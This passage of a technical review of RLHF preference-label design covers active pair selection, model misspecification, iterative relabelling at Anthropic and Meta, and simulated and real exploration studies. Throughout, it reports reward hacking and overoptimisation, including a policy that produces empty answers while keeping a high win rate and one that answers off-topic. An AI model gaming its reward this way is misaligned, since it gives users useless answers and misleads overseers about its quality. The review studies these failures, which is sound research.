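Zhao and Jun consider d unrelated pairs, each with its own weight, where every gap is 1 except one, which is a small ε. A rule based on width labels all the pairs about equally often until it has settled the closest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule drops the easy pairs early and takes on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the width rule takes 10,000 labels and theirs takes 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

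On the Anthropic dialogues, their rule produced reward models that predicted preferences more accurately than those from five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers, the rule's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller than its advantage over some other methods, and some confidence intervals included zero.

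Zhao and Jun's argument is sound if the goal is to predict every preference in the pool. Someone training a policy has less reason to care about near-ties. If two answers' scores differ by 0.01, labellers prefer the better one 50.25% of the time. Finding out which is better takes about 160,000 labels, and a policy that gives the worse answer loses only 0.01 in score. The sizes of the larger gaps matter more, because they determine how strongly the policy will favour one answer. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final policy, a question Han and colleagues address with their trace.

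A second version of their method, with a proven guarantee, ends by collecting new labels for every chosen pair and fitting the model only to those. It does this because the confidence intervals behind the guarantee would not be valid if the model were fitted to labels that had influenced the choice of pairs. Developers who choose pairs in stages have the same problem when they calculate uncertainty.

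### When the score is not a weighted sum

All these guarantees rely on *realizability*, the assumption that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces people's true preferences exactly. In their version, Han and colleagues assume that the model can represent the best policy.

The example with four answers shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose labellers value detail at 2 and friendliness at 1, but find an answer that has both too rambling and like it no better than the plain one. The true gaps between the plain answer and the detailed, friendly and combined answers are then 2, 1 and 0. No pair of weights for detail and friendliness can produce all three. The table shows how often labellers prefer each answer to the plain one, and what two fitted models predict.

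| | Detailed | Friendly | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preference | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Model fitted to the detailed and friendly pairs | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| Model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs | 68% | 53% | 70% |

A developer using the D-optimal design for weights of 2 and 1 never labels the combined pair. The model fits the other two pairs perfectly and gives the combined answer the highest score, so training on its scores teaches the policy to produce that answer. Zhao and Jun's rule would not choose the combined pair either. After 200 labels on each of the other two pairs, the model's 95% interval for the combined pair's gap runs from about 2.5 to 3.5, so the gap already appears to be positive.

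With equal shares, the model is wrong by 20 percentage points on every pair, and it still scores the combined answer highest. But with 100 labels per pair, each 20-point gap is at least four standard errors, so a lack-of-fit test would detect the problem. The developer could then add a feature for the combination.

When no parameters fit exactly, maximum likelihood gives the ones that fit best on average over the labelled pairs, so the design determines which wrong model the developer gets. The upper bounds then fail, because some error remains however many labels the developer collects. The lower bounds are still informative, because they show how hard the problem is even when the model is right.

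Other recent work separates these two sources of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that calculates its features from an imperfect model of its surroundings. The error in the learner's estimated rewards has the usual term for limited data and another for wrong features. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that a stricter assumption about how people give feedback lowers the measurable error but increases the unknown error if the assumption is false. The confidence intervals in these preference designs cover only the measurable error.

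In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses preference queries to fill such gaps. The method first identifies which features a person's teaching has left underspecified, then asks the person to compare robot movements that would help settle them. The paper also cites methods that flag human input none of the robot's hypotheses can explain, a check similar in spirit to a lack-of-fit test. In the example, a query about detail or friendliness alone would not reveal that the two interact badly, but labels on the combined answer would be this kind of unexplained input.

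Han and colleagues acknowledge that realizability may hold only approximately for large neural networks, and offer the IMDb experiment as a test under such a mismatch. The results are encouraging about average performance, but they do not establish that the selected pairs would expose a false optimum. Liu and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that features that cannot express people's preferences may bias the estimated rewards, and they include a simulation with a nonlinear reward to show that their method can still work.

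### When the features change

Developers usually retrain the whole network on the labels, not just the weights on its last layer. This changes the features, so z changes for every pair. The labels remain valid because they record which answer people preferred, but a design that was optimal for the old features may be poor for the new ones. For example, if two answers had nearly identical old features, z was close to zero and the pair appeared to offer almost no information, although the retrained network may need to distinguish them.

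Han and colleagues' theorem comes closest of these results to covering this case. It allows the score to be a nonlinear function of the parameters and replaces the feature difference with the gradient of the score gap. In principle, it covers a fully retrained network if the network can represent the best policy. But the number of labels the theorem requires grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 96,480 labels in the larger dialogue experiment would almost certainly be too few for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the IMDb experiment, Han and colleagues calculated the design from the starting model's last-layer features and then trained all the parameters, so the design was only an approximation.

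Zhao and Jun froze the network and trained only the final weights, partly so that changing features would not confound the comparison between methods. Liu and colleagues' 2024 theory applies most directly to this setup. In their later survey, Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep reward models.

Developers can recalculate the features and the design after each retraining, and set aside some labels for randomly chosen pairs. If the model is right and a share s of the labels goes to random pairs, the information matrix is at least 1 − s times that of the optimal design, so matching that design's precision takes at most 1/(1 − s) times as many labels. With a tenth of the labels on random pairs, that is at most 11% more.

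In the example, choosing pairs at random for 40 of the 400 labels would put about 13 labels on the combined pair. The model fitted to the other two pairs predicts that labellers will choose the combined answer 12 or 13 times, but they would actually choose it about 6 or 7 times. A pool with thousands of prompts would need many more random labels, because the misfit may affect only a few prompts.

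## Four rounds of relabelling in a simulated experiment

The designs above choose pairs from answers that already exist. In a repeated loop, each round's optimisation determines which answers exist in the next round. Developers must also decide whether to keep or discard the old labels, and whether to continue training the latest policy or go back to the original one.

### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

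Anthropic began refreshing its labels because its reward models were less reliable at high scores. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model agreed with labellers less often when both answers in a pair scored highly. Good answers may be harder to tell apart, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. But the dataset also contained few very good answers, a shortage that new labels could fix.

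They therefore had labellers compare answers from the best policy they had. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they added the new labels to all the old ones, fitted a new reward model and trained a new policy from the original model. Optimisation tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they showed labellers answers from several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

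Bai and colleagues also tested whether fresh labels helped when the total number of labels stayed roughly the same. They trained one policy on about 44,000 labels for answers from the first model, and another on about 15,000 labels from each of three stages: the first model, best-of-n samples and the weekly policies. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The test's main weakness is that the labellers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant.

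Even with weekly updates, the reward model overestimated how much labellers would like the later policies. Much of this gap arose because the policy was trained to write a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while labellers talked to the policy from beginning to end. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried training on longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The policy exploited the same patterns as in single-reply training, so realistic conversations are not enough unless someone labels them.

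Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained five successive versions, collecting new on-policy labels before each one and starting from the base model each time. The two answers in a pair came from different versions of the model and were sampled with varying amounts of randomness.

Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on high-scoring answers from the previous version. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the policy's training data and reported that this solved the problem, though it gave no figures. Meta used all the helpfulness labels it had collected to train its helpfulness reward model.

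Meta also drew answers from both the old and the new policy for the next batch of labelling, which let it compare the two on new prompts without collecting extra labels.

### Updates disclosed since 2025

The most detailed recent account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Meta. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper presents the work as climbing an unknown surface by sampling around the current position, fitting reward models to the results, taking a step and measuring again. This is almost exactly Box and Wilson's procedure, and it shares the difficulty of choosing a step size.

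The goal was to raise engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use the characters. Each of the eight versions released after the public launch had a seven-day trial in which randomly chosen users got the new model and others kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement.

Version 12 was the exception. On conversations sampled from users, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the trial, the number of people engaging hardly changed, but they engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit.

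This limits step size, as the KL penalty does, but in units of predicted improvement. If the score gap were the same for every prompt, a 65% win rate would correspond to a gap of 0.62 and 70.7% to a gap of 0.88. The next three versions stayed under the limit and did well. One failure and three successes are weak evidence for setting the limit at a particular number, but the disagreement between the two win rates was a useful warning and required no new labels.

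Some developers don't relabel at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, optimises its policy against an existing public reward model and takes its prompts from Anthropic's published dialogues. It lowers the scores of overlong answers by a fixed penalty. Such a penalty can correct a known error in the reward model, but the recipe has no step for finding others.

### The simulated experiment

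Neither company could rerun its whole project with the opposite choices. Wolf and colleagues could, because they used a gold reward model in place of labellers. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each round went as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF.
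2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns from the labels.
4. A policy trains against the reward model for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the reward model and the gold model both score its answers to 2,000 other instructions.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with eight random seeds for most settings. They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
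|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round | Pooling did best, and sampling slightly better than the latest round only |
| Reward model | Latest only; average score of all so far; lowest score of any so far; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
| Where the policy starts | Original model; latest policy; a point in between | The original model was the most robust |

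The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, so a policy that had moved 200 nats lost just 0.02 points of reward. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10⁸⁷ draws to move that far. The experiment is therefore a stress test of the reward model, since the penalty barely limits how far the policy moves.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, every policy that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. Slight overoptimisation remained under all settings.

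However, the first round was a weak starting point, because its 1,000 labels were only about half as many as Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The threshold may differ for other models and data, but a developer who starts with 100,000 labels would probably gain less from repeating the round.

### More labels or fresher labels

Pooling did clearly better than the other two ways of combining labels, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels and the others had 1,000 each. When Wolf and colleagues held the total at 1,000, mixing old and new labels was only slightly better than using only the newest. Most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from having more labels, which is also how Wolf and colleagues explain it. This makes little difference to a developer who has already paid for the old labels,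 because keeping them only adds training time.

Another comparison in the same data shows the effect of fresh labels more cleanly. When the reward model used only the latest labels, the first and fourth rounds both had 1,000 labels and started the policy from the original model. The main difference was that the answers labelled for the fourth round came from an optimised policy. The fourth-round policy did much better than the first-round policy and did not collapse. This result comes from only four seeds, but it agrees with Bai and colleagues' test with human labellers.

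Wolf and colleagues did not run a single round with 4,000 labels on the original model's answers. That run would show how much a developer gains by splitting a fixed labelling budget into rounds.

Gains became small after three rounds. Some slowing was likely anyway, because the pool grew by 100% in the second round, 50% in the third and 33% in the fourth. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) found a similar pattern in image generation, where a reward model updated with each new generator's images improved in every round, but only marginally after several.

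A plateau does not prove that the loop has settled. The standard theorem on convergence to a performatively stable model assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally fails this condition. With a KL penalty as small as theirs, a score gap of 0.001 could determine which of two answers a fully optimised policy gives.

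### Combining old reward models

A developer could keep the old reward models instead of the old labels. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or parameters of all the reward models so far gave similar results to using the latest one. One likely reason is that each model was trained on answers from only one stage, so the average at any stage combined one model that had relevant data with others that were extrapolating.

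At 160 million parameters, averaging the models' scores and taking the lowest one both worked much better and came close to pooling by the fourth round. The lowest score is high only if every model scores the answer highly, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting an error that only one model makes. However, developers must run all the reward models throughout training.

### Restarting the policy

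When each round started from the latest policy, the policies overoptimised again in the second round and had an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Policies that used labels sampled in the same way but restarted from the original model improved every round, so the difference came from the starting point.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after prolonged optimisation. If a policy gives nearly the same poor answer twice, a label on the pair provides almost no information about what a good answer would look like. The KL penalty doesn't help, because it now penalises moving away from the overoptimised policy.

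They also tried a compromise called *linear interpolation towards initialisation*. If the last round started with parameters θ_start and ended with θ_end, the next round starts at

(1 − η)·θ_start + η·θ_end

where η is between 0 and 1. On average, these policies improved each round, and they did better with the larger reward model. But the worst overoptimised runs did not recover.

Restarting is like returning the chemical plant to 200 °C and 200 minutes with a better equation. NIST's engineer didn't need to do this, because the yields measured along the path had shown that the new centre was better. A policy, however, reaches its new position only because the reward model predicted an improvement there. Restarting is also much easier for a developer, who can keep an exact copy of the original model.

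Restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because every round has to repeat the earlier training. It also means that Wolf and colleagues' best setting does not test Gao and colleagues' formula for k rounds, because each round trains the policy all the way from its starting point, against a better reward model each time.

The choices may also interact. Pooling, for example, may matter more for a policy that restarts, because that policy passes through the region of the old labels again. Wolf and colleagues mostly varied one choice at a time, so their results cannot settle this. A full factorial experiment would have 36 combinations. Each run takes about 53 hours on one processor, including the gold model's scoring, so eight seeds of each combination would take about 15,000 hours. Running a well-chosen fraction of the combinations could be enough to estimate the main interactions in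 much less time.

### What average scores hide

The usual check for overoptimisation compares the average scores from the reward model and the gold model. The averages can agree even when the reward model has serious errors. Suppose it overrates one answer in 20 by 5 points and underrates the other 19 by 0.26 points each. Its average is almost exactly right, but a policy that optimises against it will learn to give the overrated answer.

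Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of scores. They first rescaled each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because shifting all the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant does not change which policy is better. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(r, g)

Here r and r′ are the reward model's scores for two different answers, and g and g′ are scores from the gold model. The function k measures the similarity of two scores, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both models produce the same distribution of scores, scores from different models are on average as similar as scores from the same model, and the MMD is zero.

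In every round, the MMD rose again at high KL divergence, after the policy had moved beyond the kind of answers in the labelled data. The rise was fastest in the first round. In later rounds it occurred even though the average scores were close, so the reward model still had errors that the averages did not show.

The MMD can also miss errors, because it compares the overall distributions of the two models' scores rather than their scores for each answer. If the gold model scores two answers 1 and −1 and the reward model scores them −1 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the models rank the answers in opposite order. In Wolf and colleagues' results, using only the latest labels gave a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, but pooling gave better policies. A statistician would also plot the difference between the two scores for each answer and look for patterns, such as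 larger errors on longer answers.

### Why a seller should forget and a reward model should not

Wolf and colleagues found that pooling worked best. This does not conflict with Besbes and Zeevi's first theorem, which covers a seller who discards old sales data.

Old sales distort the slope of the straight line the seller fits, but a reward model with 70 million parameters can more easily fit old and new answers at once. The reward model also has to be accurate on the old answers, because a restarted policy begins by producing answers like them, while the seller has no reason to return to the old prices.

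Whether to pool older labels with new ones also depends on the number of labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how often labellers prefer the longer of two answers from the current policy. With 1,000 new labels, the standard error is up to 1.6 percentage points. Adding three older batches of the same size halves the standard error, but it also biases the estimate if labellers felt differently about length in the older answers. Pooling gives a lower average squared error as long as this bias is less than 1.4 points. With 100,000 labels per batch, the bias must be less than 0.14 points.

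This is the same trade-off as in Box and Draper's calculation. Wolf and colleagues used small batches, where noise dominates, while Besbes and Zeevi's theorem describes what happens as the batches grow without limit. A developer with a lot of data can decide whether to keep the old labels by fitting the reward model with and without them and seeing which version better predicts a held-out set of new labels. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing, which would be enough to detect a large difference.

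### When new labels reinforce the error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are less optimistic about refitting. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, they argue that a policy can exploit an error in the reward model and then produce data that reinforce it, much as the airline's sales figures did. In their main simulation, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions, the true utility has a single sharp peak, and the reward model is a small neural network. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away.

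This simulation differs from Wolf and colleagues' best setting in nearly every respect. The policy continued from its current state instead of restarting, and the reward model learned from only the last 50 points, with five new ones at each of 4,000 steps. The random variation around the policy shrank from 0.1 to 0.001, so the reward model probably learned little from later points about which direction was better. In further tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger one often did much better.

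Gauthier and colleagues propose adding a correction to the policy's reward. When the reward model learns from numerical ratings, a simplified version of the correction is proportional to

−(r − U)·‖∇r‖²

where r is the reward model's score for an answer, U is its true utility and ‖∇r‖² measures how much one training step on that answer would change its score. The policy therefore loses reward for answers that the reward model overrates and that fresh labels would quickly correct. Since nobody knows U, they also tried estimating the correction from the change in an answer's score between two successive reward models. If the latest refit lowered the score, the policy treats the answer as still overrated.

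They tested both versions on a billion-parameter policy, and another language model judged the answers to 817 questions. With the true preferences available, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version a developer could use won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The test compared the policies with each other and not with the starting model, so it does not show that the ordinary policy had collapsed.

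*Alignment Tampering* (2026) took policies that had learned an unwanted bias and applied a recipe close to Wolf and colleagues' best one, with pooled labels and a restart each round. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. Early rounds rapidly amplified the bias and later rounds suppressed it, but the later policies also lost some of their improvement in win rate.

By the time of the recovery, nearly all the policy's answers were biased, so most new pairs had the bias in both answers. Such pairs contain no direct evidence against the bias, but they led to the recovery by reducing the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased. This weakened the link the reward model had learned between the bias and being preferred. An exploration budget would address the bias directly by having labellers compare biased answers with unbiased ones of similar quality.

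### What a gold reward model cannot test

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the models trained on its labels because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. Wolf and colleagues' gold model was 100 times the size of their smaller reward models, so their experiment includes misfit from limited capacity. But nobody knows whether the gap between people and a real reward model is similar in size or kind.

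The gold model is also a network trained on preference data, and at 200 nats from the starting policy it may be scoring text unlike its training data. A fall in the gold score at that distance is good evidence that the two models disagree, but weaker evidence that people would dislike the answers. A more worrying possibility is that both models overrate the same answers, because the result would then look like a success. Bai and colleagues had the same concern when they used one reward model to check a policy trained against another.

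A gold model also gives every answer a single score, so if it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. Human preferences may not be consistent in this way. Bai and colleagues suggest this is one reason their reward model overestimated later policies. If labellers prefer A to B by 2 points and B to C by 2 points, the Bradley-Terry model implies a gap of 4 between A and C, but the real gap may well be smaller.

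The gold model's standards stay fixed as well. Human labellers may expect more after weeks of talking to better models, and developers hire new labellers and rewrite the instructions. Old labels then measure a slightly different target from new ones, which makes pooling them less attractive than it looks in a simulation. A gold model also gives an answer the same score every time, so researchers who want disagreement between labellers have to add it and guess what it looks like.

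## Spending labels on exploration: two studies that disagree

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the gold model labelled whichever two answers the latest policy wrote. A developer could instead choose the most informative pairs in every round. Two studies from early 2026 tested this idea and reached opposite conclusions. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a Google DeepMind method that used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of 200,000 ordinary ones. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that choosing pairs brought no consistent gain over picking them at random and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long.

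### Labelling the pair on which 100 reward models disagree

Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, stood in for labellers. It turned each score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability and drew the label at random, so the labels were noisy, as people's are. The method repeats four steps:

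1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 new prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, 100 reward models predict how likely the first answer is to win.
3. The simulator labels the pair for which these predictions vary most.
4. The reward models and the policy train briefly on the results.

The 100 reward models form an *ensemble* of small networks, called heads, on top of one large shared network. Each head sums the outputs of two networks, a random one that stays fixed and one that learns. Where there are plenty of labels, the learning part can compensate for the random part, so the heads agree, but elsewhere their random parts make their predictions differ.

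Disagreement is different from expecting a close contest. Let p be one head's prediction and p̄ the average over all heads. The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first part is the noise that would remain if the true probability were known, and the second is the uncertainty about that probability. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the parts are 0.09 and 0.16. If every head predicts 50%, the parts are 0.25 and 0. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but a label would help show which heads are right only in the first.

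In one test prompt, the task was to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. Before any preference training, the heads' outputs differed least for the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

### Fresh labels or well-chosen labels

The tenfold saving does not come from choosing pairs alone. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

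| Method | Pair that the simulator labels | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the starting policy | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two random answers out of sixteen from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The pair out of sixteen with the most disagreement | Every 64 labels |

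Like Wolf and colleagues' best recipe, the periodic method pools all the labels and restarts from the original model each time. All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and the information-directed one did best. The "10x" figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves but give no multiple for the steps in between.

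The last two rows give the cleanest test of exploration. The information-directed reward model also had a larger head, but a larger head did not help the other methods, so most of the difference probably comes from how the pairs were chosen. The step from periodic to online is harder to interpret because the online method does more than update more often. It also trains the policy on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of sixteen, and on extra prompts without labels. At 20,000 labels, the periodic method has not made its first update, while the online method has made about 300.

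Unlike the periodic method, the online methods never restart the policy. Wolf and colleagues' policies overoptimised when they continued from one round to the next, but they trained for 6,000 steps between batches of labels. Asghari and colleagues' policy moves only slightly before new labels arrive, just as the engineer measures after each step. Its KL penalty also works differently, pulling the policy towards a running average of its own recent parameters, which limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually goes.

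### The collapse of online training

Another reason online training has often failed is that the win rate collapses after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier copy of the policy, but both gave worse results than their eventual solution, which they call an *affirmative nudge*.

The ordinary update raises or lowers an answer's log-probability in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that the answer beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.7 for one answer, it is 0.3 for the other, so the values of p − ½ are +0.2 and −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number to both values. If that number were 0.02, they would become +0.22 and −0.18.

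Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works. It may work because of their sampling method, which draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the five most probable under the policy. When training makes an answer less likely, some of the freed probability can go to tokens outside the top five. Those tokens never appear in training, so their probability never gets pushed back down. The nudge would counteract this drift by favouring the answers the policy does sample.

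The nudge contains no information about preferences, yet it prevented the collapse without extra labels. So a falling win rate doesn't prove that the reward model fits badly. A developer who assumed it did could use up the labels set aside for exploration trying to fix a fault in the optimiser.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels, used their way, would match 1 billion offline labels. They fitted this formula to the win rates of both methods, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method:

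win rate = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b)

Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match n chosen labels grows as a power of n. The power must be about 2.2 for the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at 1 million. With a power of 2, the saving at 1 million would be 500-fold.

The study had 200,000 training prompts, each used for one label, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. It also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough. The experiment supports the tenfold saving, but the thousandfold saving depends on extrapolating the curves far beyond the data.

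### Random pairs as a strong baseline

Oh and colleagues tested four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They used an online version of DPO, so the policy learned directly from labelled pairs of its own answers. The judges that labelled the pairs were all automated and ranged from a weak reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa to OpenAI's GPT-5.

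Their active rule first selects the prompts for which the policy's answers are least predictable. From the answers to those prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit score, λ·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

The results cover 27 combinations of model, judge and task, most of them averaged over three runs. Random pairs gave a higher win rate than the active rule in 17 of the 27. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random pairs won in all six combinations, and the largest gap was 85% to 66%, for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness.

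The rule was also slow: a cycle of generating answers, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The delay matters most when the judge is software. If people had to label 64 pairs at a minute each, another three minutes of computing would be worthwhile for a rule that saved labels, but this rule did not save any.

Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit. On harmlessness, some of the Gemma-2B runs with random pairs lost much of their accuracy on standard benchmarks, while the active runs did not. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs:

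| Judge | Pairs | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Random | 55% ± 20 | −9.55 ± 15.90 |
| Beaver | Active | 76% ± 20 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | Random | 79% ± 32 | −12.35 ± 14.08 |
| DeBERTa | Active | 97% ± 0.4 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

Two unharmed runs and a third that lost about 28 points would produce the first row, so these averages may reflect only one or two collapsed runs each. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six with random pairs and in three with active pairs, with two combinations in both counts. Random pairs alone did this badly in four combinations and active pairs alone in one, a split that could easily arise by chance.

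### A winning policy that says nothing

One run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model specialised in safety, shows that a win rate can be misleading. The policy's answers averaged 206 characters at the start, 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the policy's win rate was above 70%.

A policy trained on DeBERTa's labels replied to a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. With this judge, policies sometimes had win rates above 90% but lost more than 10 points on benchmarks. Selecting different pairs can't fix a judge that prefers empty or irrelevant answers, because its labels will keep reinforcing the error.

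With the stronger GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, randomly chosen pairs gave higher win rates for all three models, but actively chosen pairs gave slightly better benchmark results.

The benchmarks make this study more informative about false optima than DeepMind's. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to label training pairs and to compute the win rate on 1,000 new prompts. This is a fair test of how quickly a policy learns the simulator's preferences, and it would detect a policy that exploited errors in the small reward model. But it can't detect errors in the simulator itself, a limit that applies to any gold reward model. Oh and colleagues' win rates have the same weakness, which only the benchmarks exposed. The benchmarks are still a coarse check, because a policy could become long-winded without losing accuracy on them.

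### Explaining the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. DeepMind's headline figure compares chosen labels on fresh answers with random labels on old answers. Oh and colleagues compare chosen and random labels on fresh answers only. Their result is therefore comparable to the gap between DeepMind's last two methods, which is smaller than the headline gap.

The selection rules also differ. DeepMind's rule selects pairs on which reward models disagree, while the second stage of Oh and colleagues' rule selects pairs that the policy already separates confidently. Such a pair produces a large DPO update only if the label contradicts the policy. At the start of an online run, the policy is identical to π₀, so every implicit score is zero and the rule can't distinguish between pairs. Descriptions of this kind of rule also vary. *CoAct* (2026) takes its certainty rule from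 the same earlier work but selects the pairs with the *lowest* certainty. Oh and colleagues list the use of a single active rule among their limitations.

Large gaps can still be useful. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared many selection rules using the same prompts, answers and judge. They trained both a DPO policy and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the improvement over the base model on a scale from 0 to 1:

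| How the rule selects a pair | DPO policy, four benchmarks | Reward model, one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which answer wins | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One answer that looks good, one that looks bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pair was therefore clearly worse than random for DPO and about as good as random for the reward model. DPO learns directly from the labelled answers, and two similar answers reveal little about what a good answer looks like. In DeepMind's method, the label mainly improves the reward model, and the policy then learns mostly from other pairs with larger gaps. This supports DeepMind's decision to use different pairs for training the reward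 model and the policy. Asghari and colleagues also report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive.

The most likely reason that large gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues is the pool of answers. Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from 30 language models of very different ability, so some answers were much better than others, and they estimated the gaps with a separately trained ensemble. Oh and colleagues drew all their answers from one policy and used that same policy to estimate the gaps.

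Exploration by disagreement is still sometimes possible with DPO. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), the policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. The judge labels the prompts on which the votes are divided, and the ensemble labels the rest. The method also discards pairs that the reward models rate as nearly tied, which Zhao and Jun would label first.

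With Llama-3-8B, this method scored 40.6% on AlpacaEval, an outside benchmark, after 6,600 judge labels, while ordinary online DPO scored 40.5% after 38,400. Each score comes from a single run, and an earlier ensemble method did as well with 9,300 labels. In a smaller model, Singhal and colleagues also compared their method with one that sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random. Choosing by disagreement did better in all three paired runs, which would happen by luck one time in eight. With the smallest model, no method clearly won on AlpacaEval.

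The number of labels explains less of the disagreement, because Oh and colleagues used sets of 10,000 prompts, and DeepMind and Singhal and colleagues both report benefits at similar scales. The judge matters in some cases. For one model, both methods won 97% of comparisons against the starting model under DeBERTa, which left almost no room for better selection to help. But random pairs also did well with judges that left plenty of room for improvement.

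The strongest explanations for the disagreement are therefore the baseline, the rule for choosing pairs and the separate reward model. Testing both rules and random pairs, each with and without a separate reward model, would show how much each explanation matters. All six combinations should use the same prompts and the same judge.

### When optimism explores the wrong pairs

Another approach to exploration is *optimism*, which treats an uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow. This works well when each trial reveals an option's value, because trying a bad option lowers its estimated value until it is no longer chosen. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that optimism can fail badly with preference labels, which reveal only differences in value between options.

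Their first example has one good answer, which scores 1, and two bad ones, which score 0. The policy starts by giving all three equally often. The method they analyse, VPO, draws both answers in a comparison from the current policy, but its optimism is about how far answers might outscore a fixed mixture of answers, which in this example is mostly the good one.

With probability 4/9, the first comparison leaves out the good answer. Nothing in the data then rules out that a bad answer is much better than the good one, so optimism assumes that it is. The next policy gives the good answer with probability at most

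1 / (2 + e^(r_max/λ))

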